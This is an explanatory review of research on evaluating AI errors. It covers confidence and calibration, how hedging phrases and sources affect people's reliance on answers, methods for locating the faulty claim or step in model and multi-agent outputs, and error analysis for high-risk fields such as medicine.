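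How an agent reached its answer may be a better warning. With the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol used up its search budget in about a fifth of cases and had to answer with what it had found. It was right in 44% of those cases and in 88% of the others. For Fable 5, the figures were 72% and 87%. Agents probably use up the budget more often on harder questions, but users can still use this sign to decide which answers to check.

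*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) miss much of what can go wrong with an agent, because before it answers it repeatedly has to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help. An agent that is too confident early on may stop searching before it finds the document that would have changed its answer.

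### Long answers that are partly right

A single confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which parts are wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) studied confidence in long answers from more than 50 models. It used tasks with exactly one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), so that a program could mark every number as right or wrong. It measured confidence mainly from the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text as it writes, which worked better than asking the model for a percentage.

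A model's confidence can have a good AUROC across many long answers yet be of little use within any one of them. If the model is confident on easy tasks and unsure on hard ones, right items will rank above wrong ones when all its answers are pooled. But a user with one answer needs to know which of its items to doubt. For many models, AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often barely better than chance at picking out the wrong numbers. Confidence separated right from wrong better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than for single items.

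Reasoning improved models' accuracy and calibration but made their confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this ranking, was 23.3% lower than for similar models that did not reason. Amit and colleagues found that greater accuracy explained the better calibration. An overconfident model that gets more answers right has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, even if it is no better at recognizing the answers it gets wrong.

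Developers can repair calibration afterwards by replacing a model's stated confidence with the accuracy measured in that confidence band. In the mathematics example, they would replace any figure from 80% to 89% with 37.5%. Amit and colleagues found that this kind of correction gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but made the ranking of answers by confidence worse. One likely reason is that every answer in a band gets the same figure, which removes any differences between them.

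### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots seldom show a confidence figure, so people have to judge from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in an answer with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

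The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Their internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers' estimates did, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 compared with about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' explanations left out useful information, present in their internal probabilities, about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were.

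In another experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how long its explanation was. Readers were less confident when the text began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

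Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings for answers where the two matched. Readers' calibration and ranking both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most readers didn't know the subject, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the reader can look it up, ask someone or leave the question open.

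Developers who want to express uncertainty in words have to choose those words carefully. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase it began with.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---:|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
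| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, but "pretty confident" persuaded far more people. Even "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, persuaded more people than "I'm pretty sure".

An experiment in September 2023 tested the effect of expressions of doubt on 404 people answering yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. When none of the AI's answers expressed doubt, people gave the same answer as the AI 81% of the time and were right 64% of the time. When some of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%, so people mainly agreed less with wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. People without the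 AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet themselves, were right 74% of the time, so expressing doubt undid most of the harm from the inaccurate AI but didn't make people more accurate than they were without it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A simple measure of selectivity is the difference between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have become warier but no more selective.

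*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives both rates for 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

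| What participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

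Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But these sources were all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might have made wrong answers more convincing.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

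The best combination depends on how often the assistant is wrong. With Theta, people did slightly better with sources alone than with sources and an explanation. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would be right about 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both. This is because explanations make people more likely to accept right answers, and most of the answers would be right. At these rates, adding an explanation improves people's overall accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. With an explanation, people would still be more likely to accept the remaining errors, which may matter more than overall accuracy if those errors are dangerous.

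Some of Theta's wrong answers came with short, one-paragraph explanations that contradicted themselves. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions.

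### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implicit answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people think harder about an AI's advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw ordinary advice. Others saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, advice with pink marks on words the model had assigned a low probability, or advice that argued for an answer without naming it. The researchers made sure about half the advice was wrong.

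The table is based on their reliance ratios and covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

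All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice. With highlighting and implied answers, people also seemed to follow right advice less often, and chance could explain the small gains in selectivity. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from two questions and is one of many comparisons in the study. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

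The improvement also did not appear in the study's other task, in which the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Here the implicit version left out the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and for unhelpful advice it fell from 85% to 57%. People became warier of all advice and only slightly more selective. They also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Some may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing.

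Highlighting low-probability words can also mislead users, because a model may assign a word a low probability when several others would have done just as well, even if the fact is not in doubt. Participants knew that pink meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, but they did not become reliably better at using it.

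People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On the logic questions, Bo and colleagues found that confidence rose more after people followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they chose correctly.

### Getting people to check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments and points out that doubting an answer, checking it and deciding not to rely on it are separate steps. An interface may help users with one step but not the next.

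In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found a case of this among researchers, who should be good at checking scientific claims. Their program splits an AI answer about scientific papers into claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers each edited two AI-written texts, one with this program and one with ordinary source citations.

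The researchers trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit its text significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured editing by counting how many characters a person had to insert, delete or replace to turn the AI's text into the final version. This is a rough measure, since someone can correct a serious error by changing one number, or rewrite a whole paragraph without correcting anything. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. But participants had little time and found the extra information cluttered, which may explain why they didn't act on their doubts.

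Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested a simpler approach with 477 people, as McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants asked an AI health assistant a question, and it gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, and people found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

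Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so. Requiring the click would reach the rest, but it would also delay every answer, including those that need no checking.

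All the information in this experiment was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. The experiment can't show whether checking would also have helped people accept true answers. A good verification tool should do that, because users who find that the evidence supports an answer have reason to rely on it.

### What an evaluation should tell users

Of the measures Blanchard and colleagues review, general warnings have the weakest support. In one experiment, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Such warnings apply equally to every answer, so they don't help people choose which ones to check. More specific information looks more promising. In an experiment covering three kinds of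 task, people became better at spotting errors after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail.

An evaluation can help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it reports error rates by kind of task. Sánchez did this for the condition with irrelevant documents, breaking down accuracy by how many linked look-ups a question required.

| Linked look-ups needed | GPT-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
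|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 38.1% |
| All questions | 78.9% | 67.5% |

An analyst can't tell from GPT-5.6-sol's overall accuracy of 78.9% which answers to check first. The breakdown suggests starting with questions that draw on three or more pieces of evidence. The perfect score for two look-ups comes from only eight questions, so it doesn't show that such answers are always right.

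Users also need to know what the errors usually look like. Khaitan and colleagues examined the mathematical problems that ChatGPT had wrongly predicted it would solve, and found that it had repeatedly treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a full proof. A mathematician who knows this can go straight to the simplified problem and check whether the model has solved it.

The most practical advice describes the cases to check in terms that users can recognize. "Check any answer that the agent gave after running out of searches" is more useful than an average confidence figure, as long as the interface shows when that has happened. It is still uncertain how much such advice would change people's behaviour. None of the experiments in the review by Blanchard and colleagues compared how closely people examine error-prone and safer kinds of content.

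## How can the faulty claim or step in an output be found?

An analyst who knows only that a long answer is wrong can't tell whether to change one figure or start again, and an error often shows up far from where it began. In a simple case from *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent misreads a number it has looked up, another uses the misread number in a calculation, and the final answer repeats the result. Correcting only the final answer leaves the misreading in place, along with anything else that depends on it.

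Error localisation means finding where in an output a mistake occurs. It is easiest for claims in a text, which a checker can often test separately. It is harder for reasoning steps, which build on one another, and hardest for agents that take dozens of actions.

### Checking a text claim by claim

The usual way to check a factual text is to split it into separate statements and compare each with a source. In an invented example, an AI summarises a town council's minutes: "The library closed in 2019 because its roof was unsafe. The council set aside £400,000 for repairs but later spent the money on a car park. It has 120 spaces." According to the minutes, the council closed the library in 2019 after a failed roof inspection, set aside £400,000, moved £150,000 of that to a car park in 2021 and reopened the library in 2022.

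| Claim | In the minutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library closed in 2019 | Closure in 2019 | Supported |
| It closed because its roof was unsafe | Failed roof inspection | Supported |
| The council set aside £400,000 for repairs | The same sum | Supported |
| The council spent that £400,000 on a car park | Transfer of £150,000 | Contradicted |
| The car park has 120 spaces | Nothing | Unsupported |

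Three of the five claims are supported, so the score is 60%. The verdicts on individual claims are more useful than the score, because they let an editor know to correct one sum and to look elsewhere for the number of spaces. An unsupported claim may still be true, since another document could confirm it.

The score depends on how the text is split. Keeping the first sentence whole would leave four claims, two of them supported, for a score of 50%. Splitting too finely can hide an error. "The council spent money on a car park" is true, and the mistake is only in the words that tie the spending to the full £400,000. Claims can also lose their context. On its own, "It has 120 spaces" could be about the library, so "it" has to be replaced with "the car park" before anyone looks for evidence.

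The summary omits the library's reopening, so most readers would think it was still shut, but a checker wouldn't find this omission by checking the five claims. To find it, a checker has to start with the source, list the facts a reader needs and look for each one in the summary. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' PaperTrail program does this too. Somebody still has to decide which facts matter, because every summary leaves out most of its source.

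A model can run a version of this check on its own answer. In chain-of-verification (Dhuliawala and others, 2024), the model writes questions about the facts its answer relies on. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues adapted the method for eight open models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). The models had to answer each question without seeing the original answer. They caught 59% of wrong answers this way, compared with 55% when they reviewed the whole answer at once, and raised no more false alarms. The gain is small, perhaps because the models consulted no outside source, and a model that has learned something false will probably repeat it when asked again.

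Checking claims separately also doesn't show how they depend on each other. If a report calculates a profit margin from the wrong revenue, both figures will fail the check, but only the revenue needs to be researched again.

### The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Most steps in a piece of reasoning use earlier ones, so researchers look for the first wrong step. The steps before it can be kept. Later steps may be logically valid but rest on its false conclusion.

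*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and Claire is goalkeeper when they trade places. The model correctly made Alice the goalkeeper, but then wrote that Claire was now left midfielder instead of right midfielder. Its last sentence, which gives Claire's final position, only repeats that error.

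The model's word probabilities would not have revealed the mistake. The model gave the wrong word "left" a probability of 0.773, but only 0.252 to the harmless "At" that opened the last sentence, where "After" or "Now" would also have fitted.

Wen and colleagues therefore measure how easily a word's probability changes. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a little random noise to the embeddings of all the preceding text, do this several times, and calculate

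sensitivity of a token = variance of log P(token | preceding text with noise)

With noise added, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696 and that of "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. The probability of "at" barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.248. Another version of the method replaces the random noise with a small change chosen to make the whole response less probable, and flags the tokens whose probability falls the most.

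The researchers tested this version on maths and logic problems with three small models, using sets of 300 responses that contained a wrong step. At the stricter of two cut-offs, it located the first wrong step in 34–45% of responses, compared with 15–27% for a search for improbable tokens. At the looser cut-off, it reached only 50–59%. It can't find mistakes the model is firmly confident about, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

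Developers can also ask a model where it went wrong. In work first released in February 2026, Samanta and colleagues found that models find their errors better when they reason in separate steps. They had each model write one step at a time, with a single observation, calculation or deduction in each. When the final answer was wrong, they asked the model for the first step that it could not justify from the problem and the earlier steps. A program then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from the remaining steps. For comparison, they joined the same steps into one passage and asked the model to quote the faulty part.

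When the output was divided into discrete steps, the part that remained was free of errors in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17–67% when the output was unbroken text. The new attempt was right 2.7 times as often when the model continued from error-free text as when the text still contained the first mistake. Some of that difference may be because models both find and correct errors more easily on easy problems.

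This measure favours guesses that place the error early, because a model that always picked its first step as the faulty one would keep no steps and so never keep an error. The larger models often picked the exact step, so early guesses can't explain their results, but the percentages don't measure how often the models found the exact step.

The reference answers are also uncertain, because no human marked the errors. Three Claude models each named the first wrong step, and the researchers took the step that at least two agreed on, or the median if all three differed. All three agreed exactly in 68% of cases, to within one step in 79% and to within two steps in 86%. The researchers judged both formats against the same reference, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either set of percentages.

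In these tests the models worked only on answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. When the models had to decide for themselves which answers were wrong, they corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 would gain about two right answers and lose about three. Self-correction would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 73%, unless stronger models are also better at recognizing their right answers.

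### The decisive step in an agent's run

An agent's run can include web searches, code and messages between several agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that traditional programs raise an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result. The effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

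Many mistakes in a run do no harm, because the agent corrects them or never uses the result. Researchers therefore look for the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. For a failed run with steps 1 to T, let R(t) be the same run with step t corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to adapt. Then

decisive step = the smallest t for which step t is an error and R(t) succeeds

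Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, named this task "failure attribution" and built a benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several LLM agents work together. Human annotators marked the decisive step in each run and the agent responsible for it. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and each of these runs has at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed systems and average 29 steps, with about 130 in the longest.

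Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Step accuracy is much harder to achieve. In a run of 30 steps by three agents, a random guess has a one in three chance of picking the right agent and a one in 30 chance of picking the right step. Zhang and colleagues' best results were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps. The step result was hardly better than chance. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) picked one step at random from each run and hit the decisive one 13.7% of the time.

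Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole record and names a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads from the beginning, decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, and stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this with that half until one step is left. A record of 64 steps takes six decisions.

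Deng and colleagues repeated all three with a newer model, GLM-5.2, and compared them with their own system, DeFA.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Of the three simple methods, all-at-once was the best at identifying the agent and the worst at identifying the step. A model that reads the whole record seems to get a fair idea of where things went wrong without finding the exact point. In the step-by-step method, the model can't see whether the agents later correct a suspicious step, and one false alarm ends the search. The last column makes every method look more accurate than it is, because in a run of ten steps a guess near the middle is within three steps of most other steps.

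### Following an error back to its source

Later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this downstream contamination (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026). In one run from Who&When, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and then tried and failed to recover in later steps. A program that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of those attempts, because they look more obviously wrong than the click. Xia, Gao and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that retrieve or verify information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible (*Who Broke the System?*, 2026). Those agents were also among the ones most often at fault, which makes the bias harder to correct.

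Dependency-guided search looks for the faulty step by tracing which steps used the results of others. Deng and colleagues give an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings.

| Step | What happened | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table of films | – | Right |
| 16 | An agent called Assistant compared the two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer* | Right | Wrong |
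| 19 | The system gave the answer as five films, when it should have been six | Wrong | Wrong |

At step 16, Assistant misread one of the rankings and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, when it was just below *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth. Step 12 had supplied the right data, and step 19 only passed on the wrong count. If Assistant had read the table correctly at step 16, the count would have been six, so step 16 is the decisive one, and the annotators had marked it too. A person can do the same by hand by starting from the wrong result and tracing its inputs back, one step at a time, to a step with right inputs and a wrong output.

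*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system of this kind. It first has a language model describe how the task should go, using the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the intermediate steps at this stage, because a run can look consistent once an early mistake has set its direction.

The model then marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them. A "follow-up" builds on an earlier step, and an "error shift" introduces a new mistake. Other labels cover steps that correct an earlier error and results that no later step uses. In the film example, the link from step 16 to step 19 would be a follow-up, so the search goes back to step 16. The link from step 12 to step 16 would be an error shift, because the mistake enters at step 16. FALAT drops steps whose effects never reach the final answer and keeps at most three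 candidates. For each candidate, the model judges whether correcting it would have made the run succeed, without rerunning the task. Finally, it compares the step it chose with the steps up to two places away.

FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on the runs by algorithm-built teams and 29.1% on the longer runs by hand-designed systems. Even when guesses within five steps of the error counted as correct, its best result on the longer runs was only 53.4%.

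DeFA, from October 2026, also maps dependencies. It splits long runs into segments and gives the model the full text of one segment with summaries of the others. When Deng and colleagues removed the dependencies from the final judgement but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The right step was among DeFA's candidates in 83.2% of runs, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

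Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found a cheaper way to trace errors back. Their system, SOAP, gives each step an error score based on a small model's internal representation of it. The model's attention patterns, which show how much it draws on each earlier part of a text, then indicate which steps depend on which. SOAP uses them to adjust the scores:

new score = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it

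Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the wrong click scores 0.6 and the last failed attempt to recover, which depends on that click, scores 0.9. With γ at 0.5, the click's score rises to 1.05. The last attempt has no later steps, so its score stays at 0.9 and the click now ranks higher. SOAP reached 47.6% on the runs by algorithm-built teams and 34.5% on the others, without being given the correct answer to the task. It learns from failed runs without marked errors, but the researchers used some marked runs to choose its settings.

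### The best results so far

DeFA's 52.7% is the highest step accuracy reported for Who&When as a whole, but recent models come close with prompting alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the runs by algorithm-built teams, and Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of those by hand-designed systems. Both figures are higher than FALAT's. They correspond to 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, which suggests that the researchers tested about half the benchmark. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Terra's overall accuracy was about 47%. The gap between this and DeFA's result is too small to mean much, because the tests used different runs and models. Much of the progress since 2025 may have come from better models.

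Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier found the exact step in 47.6% of the runs by algorithm-built teams, compared with 14.3% for the same model with the best prompt. Since the classifier learned from marked runs in the same benchmark, it may have learned patterns that don't apply to other systems.

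DeFA is least accurate on long runs, where people most need help. It named the exact faulty step 45.8% of the time in runs of 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% in runs of 33 to 130 steps. In runs that long, the step it names is best treated as a place to start reading.

DeFA scored much higher, 80.3%, on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers planted errors in the runs. Planting an error removes most doubt about where the failure began. But the all-at-once method, using the same model, also scored far higher there (69.7%) than on the original benchmark (17.9%). Planted errors are probably easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, so the 80.3% is a poor guide to ordinary failures.

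### Does every failure have a decisive step?

Yeh and colleagues argue that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors together. Suppose an agent that adds up invoices uses the wrong exchange rate and also skips an invoice. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the total wrong, so neither step meets the definition. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining a decisive set, the smallest group of steps whose joint correction would have produced the right answer. FALAT mostly looks for a single step, because that is what the Who&When annotators marked. Its developers acknowledge that it may fail when errors interact.

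In other runs, correcting any one of several steps might have been enough. Xia and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked how much money collecting bottles would bring in, based on Wikipedia. One agent failed to find the price of a bottle, and another then used an assumed price. The second agent later pointed out that someone should check Wikipedia again, but the system finished without doing so. Xia and colleagues treat the use of the assumed price as decisive. A successful search would presumably have corrected the result too, so which step was at fault depends on whether the failed search counts as an error or as bad luck. Somebody repairing the system might prefer to make it do the second Wikipedia check before finishing, which would catch other bad prices as well.

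Annotators can't settle such cases because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, they can't obtain a perfect replacement for a step or rerun the task from that point. Xia and colleagues report that annotators often disagree, but give no figures. Even rerunning the task might not settle the matter, because agents vary from run to run. Huo and colleagues note that the same test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. Correcting a step may therefore only make success more likely, and the definition doesn't specify how likely success has to be.

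In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether replacing a single token could repair failures in small models. They looked for the token where an answer first went wrong and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct path. They found a suitable pair in 17.0% of failures on agent tasks and 40.7% on mathematics problems. The share of failures that one token could repair may be higher, because they excluded cases where the model had not clearly preferred the wrong token.

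Yeh and colleagues prefer to mark every step that was an error given what the agent knew at the time, was never corrected, and contributed to the failure. This suits runs with several errors better, but the steps are still hard to find. On 88 failed runs marked this way, GPT-5 had an average F1 score of 0.18, lower than the 0.26 for picking a step at random. The researchers' own program, OAT, scored 0.44. It learned from about 100 successful runs and flagged steps that departed from their usual pattern.

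An imperfect diagnosis can still help repair an agent. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to a system that studies an agent's past runs and rewrites its instructions for working with spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, the agent's accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA than with the system's original failure analysis. In the best case, it rose from 63% to 78%. The researchers did not report how often DeFA found the right step in those runs, so its explanations of what went wrong may have contributed as much to the gain as finding the exact step.

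## How does evaluation find the most harmful errors in medicine, law and other high-risk work?

Finding the faulty step in one output lets someone fix that output. A hospital that drafts thousands of notes with AI also needs to know which mistakes keep happening and which of them could hurt a patient. The usual way to find out is error analysis, in which people read a sample of outputs, sort the mistakes into failure modes (recurring ways of going wrong) and count them.

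### Sorting and counting mistakes

The guide by hamel.dev describes the procedure as engineers use it:

1. Gather about 100 varied outputs, each with a full record of how the system produced it.
2. Have somebody who knows the field read them and write a short note on the first thing wrong in each.
3. Group similar notes into failure modes and count the notes in each group.
4. Keep reading until new outputs stop adding failure modes or changing the existing ones.

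The notes come before any checklist, because reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. In the guide's example, a customer-service agent passes refund requests to staff, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realize how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several conversations.

Recording only the first mistake in an output suits an engineer who wants to know what to fix, but it can miss a more harmful mistake later on. If a clinical note attributes a remark to the wrong person in its first line and omits a penicillin allergy further down, the evaluation counts only the misattribution. In high-risk work, it makes sense to record the worst mistake as well.

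A varied sample is good for discovering failure modes but poor for estimating how common they are. Reviewers who pick out complaints and unusually long conversations will find errors more often than they occur in ordinary use, so they need a random sample to estimate rates.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital samples 200 AI-drafted visit notes at random, and reviewers find one error in each of 40 notes and none in the rest.

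| Failure mode | Notes with the error | Notes where it could occur | Rate where it could occur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remark credited to the wrong person | 16 | 200 | 8% |
| Test result missing | 12 | 120 | 10% |
| Wrong dose | 8 | 80 | 10% |
| Drug allergy left out | 4 | 16 | 25% |

The system left out the allergy for a quarter of the 16 patients who mentioned one, though missing allergies are the least common of the four problems by raw count.

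The last column is a normalised error rate. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, used this measure in a July 2026 benchmark of scientific data analysis:

normalised error rate = outputs with an error of this kind / outputs in which this kind of error could occur

The researchers sorted mistakes into five kinds, in the usual order of an analysis. A model can misunderstand the question, pick the wrong variables, apply the wrong method, misjudge how variables relate to each other, or draw a conclusion that its analysis doesn't support. Wrong methods were most common in prediction tasks (37.7%), and misjudged relationships in tasks about the mechanism behind a result (32.1%).

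Weak models often picked the wrong variables, while stronger models mostly went wrong later. That doesn't mean the stronger models were worse at the later stages, because Shi and colleagues labelled only the first error in each answer, so an answer that failed early could not also count as failing late. Suppose a model picks the wrong variables in 30 of 100 analyses and the wrong method in 14 of the other 70. If a new version always picks the right variables but is no better at choosing methods, the count of method errors will rise from 14 to about 20, even though the model has improved.

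### What an overall score hides

Splitting the counts by type of case can reveal a group that the system serves badly. Suppose a program reads 1,000 referral letters, 50 of them about children, and judges the urgency correctly in 950, so its accuracy is 95%.

| Letters | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| About adults | 950 | 915 | 35 | 96.3% |
| About children | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
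| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Children account for 5% of the letters but 30% of the errors. If the program were right about every adult and wrong about 30% of children, it would still score 98.5% overall.

The gaps in real results can be much wider. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered 58.3% of open-ended questions correctly. It was right on 94.8% of the data description questions and 34.5% of the prediction questions. The benchmark has equal numbers of six kinds of question, but few users would ask them in equal numbers. Someone whose questions were four-fifths description and one-fifth prediction could expect about 83% accuracy from the same model.

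Reviewers can't always guess in advance which groups matter. hamel.dev recommends finding them by looking for what the errors have in common, which may be something nobody would have listed, such as questions that involve working out dates. But anyone who splits a sample in enough ways will find a group that did badly by chance, so a suspicious group needs to be tested again on enough new cases. A random sample may not provide enough, since 100 referral letters would include only about five concerning children.

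### Ranking errors by harm

Counting errors gives every mistake the same weight. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a system that recorded simulated medication histories and got 98% of 2,160 data points right. Its 46 mistakes included nine wrong dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known".

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank faults in products such as cars and medical devices. A team scores each fault on how likely it is, how severe its effects would be, and how hard it would be to notice before it does harm. The team often uses a scale from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores and starts with the fault that has the highest result. The table ranks three of the hospital's errors this way, with invented scores from 1 to 5.

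| Error | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of noticing | Product | Product with severity renumbered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug allergy left out | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 128 |
| Remark credited to the wrong person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
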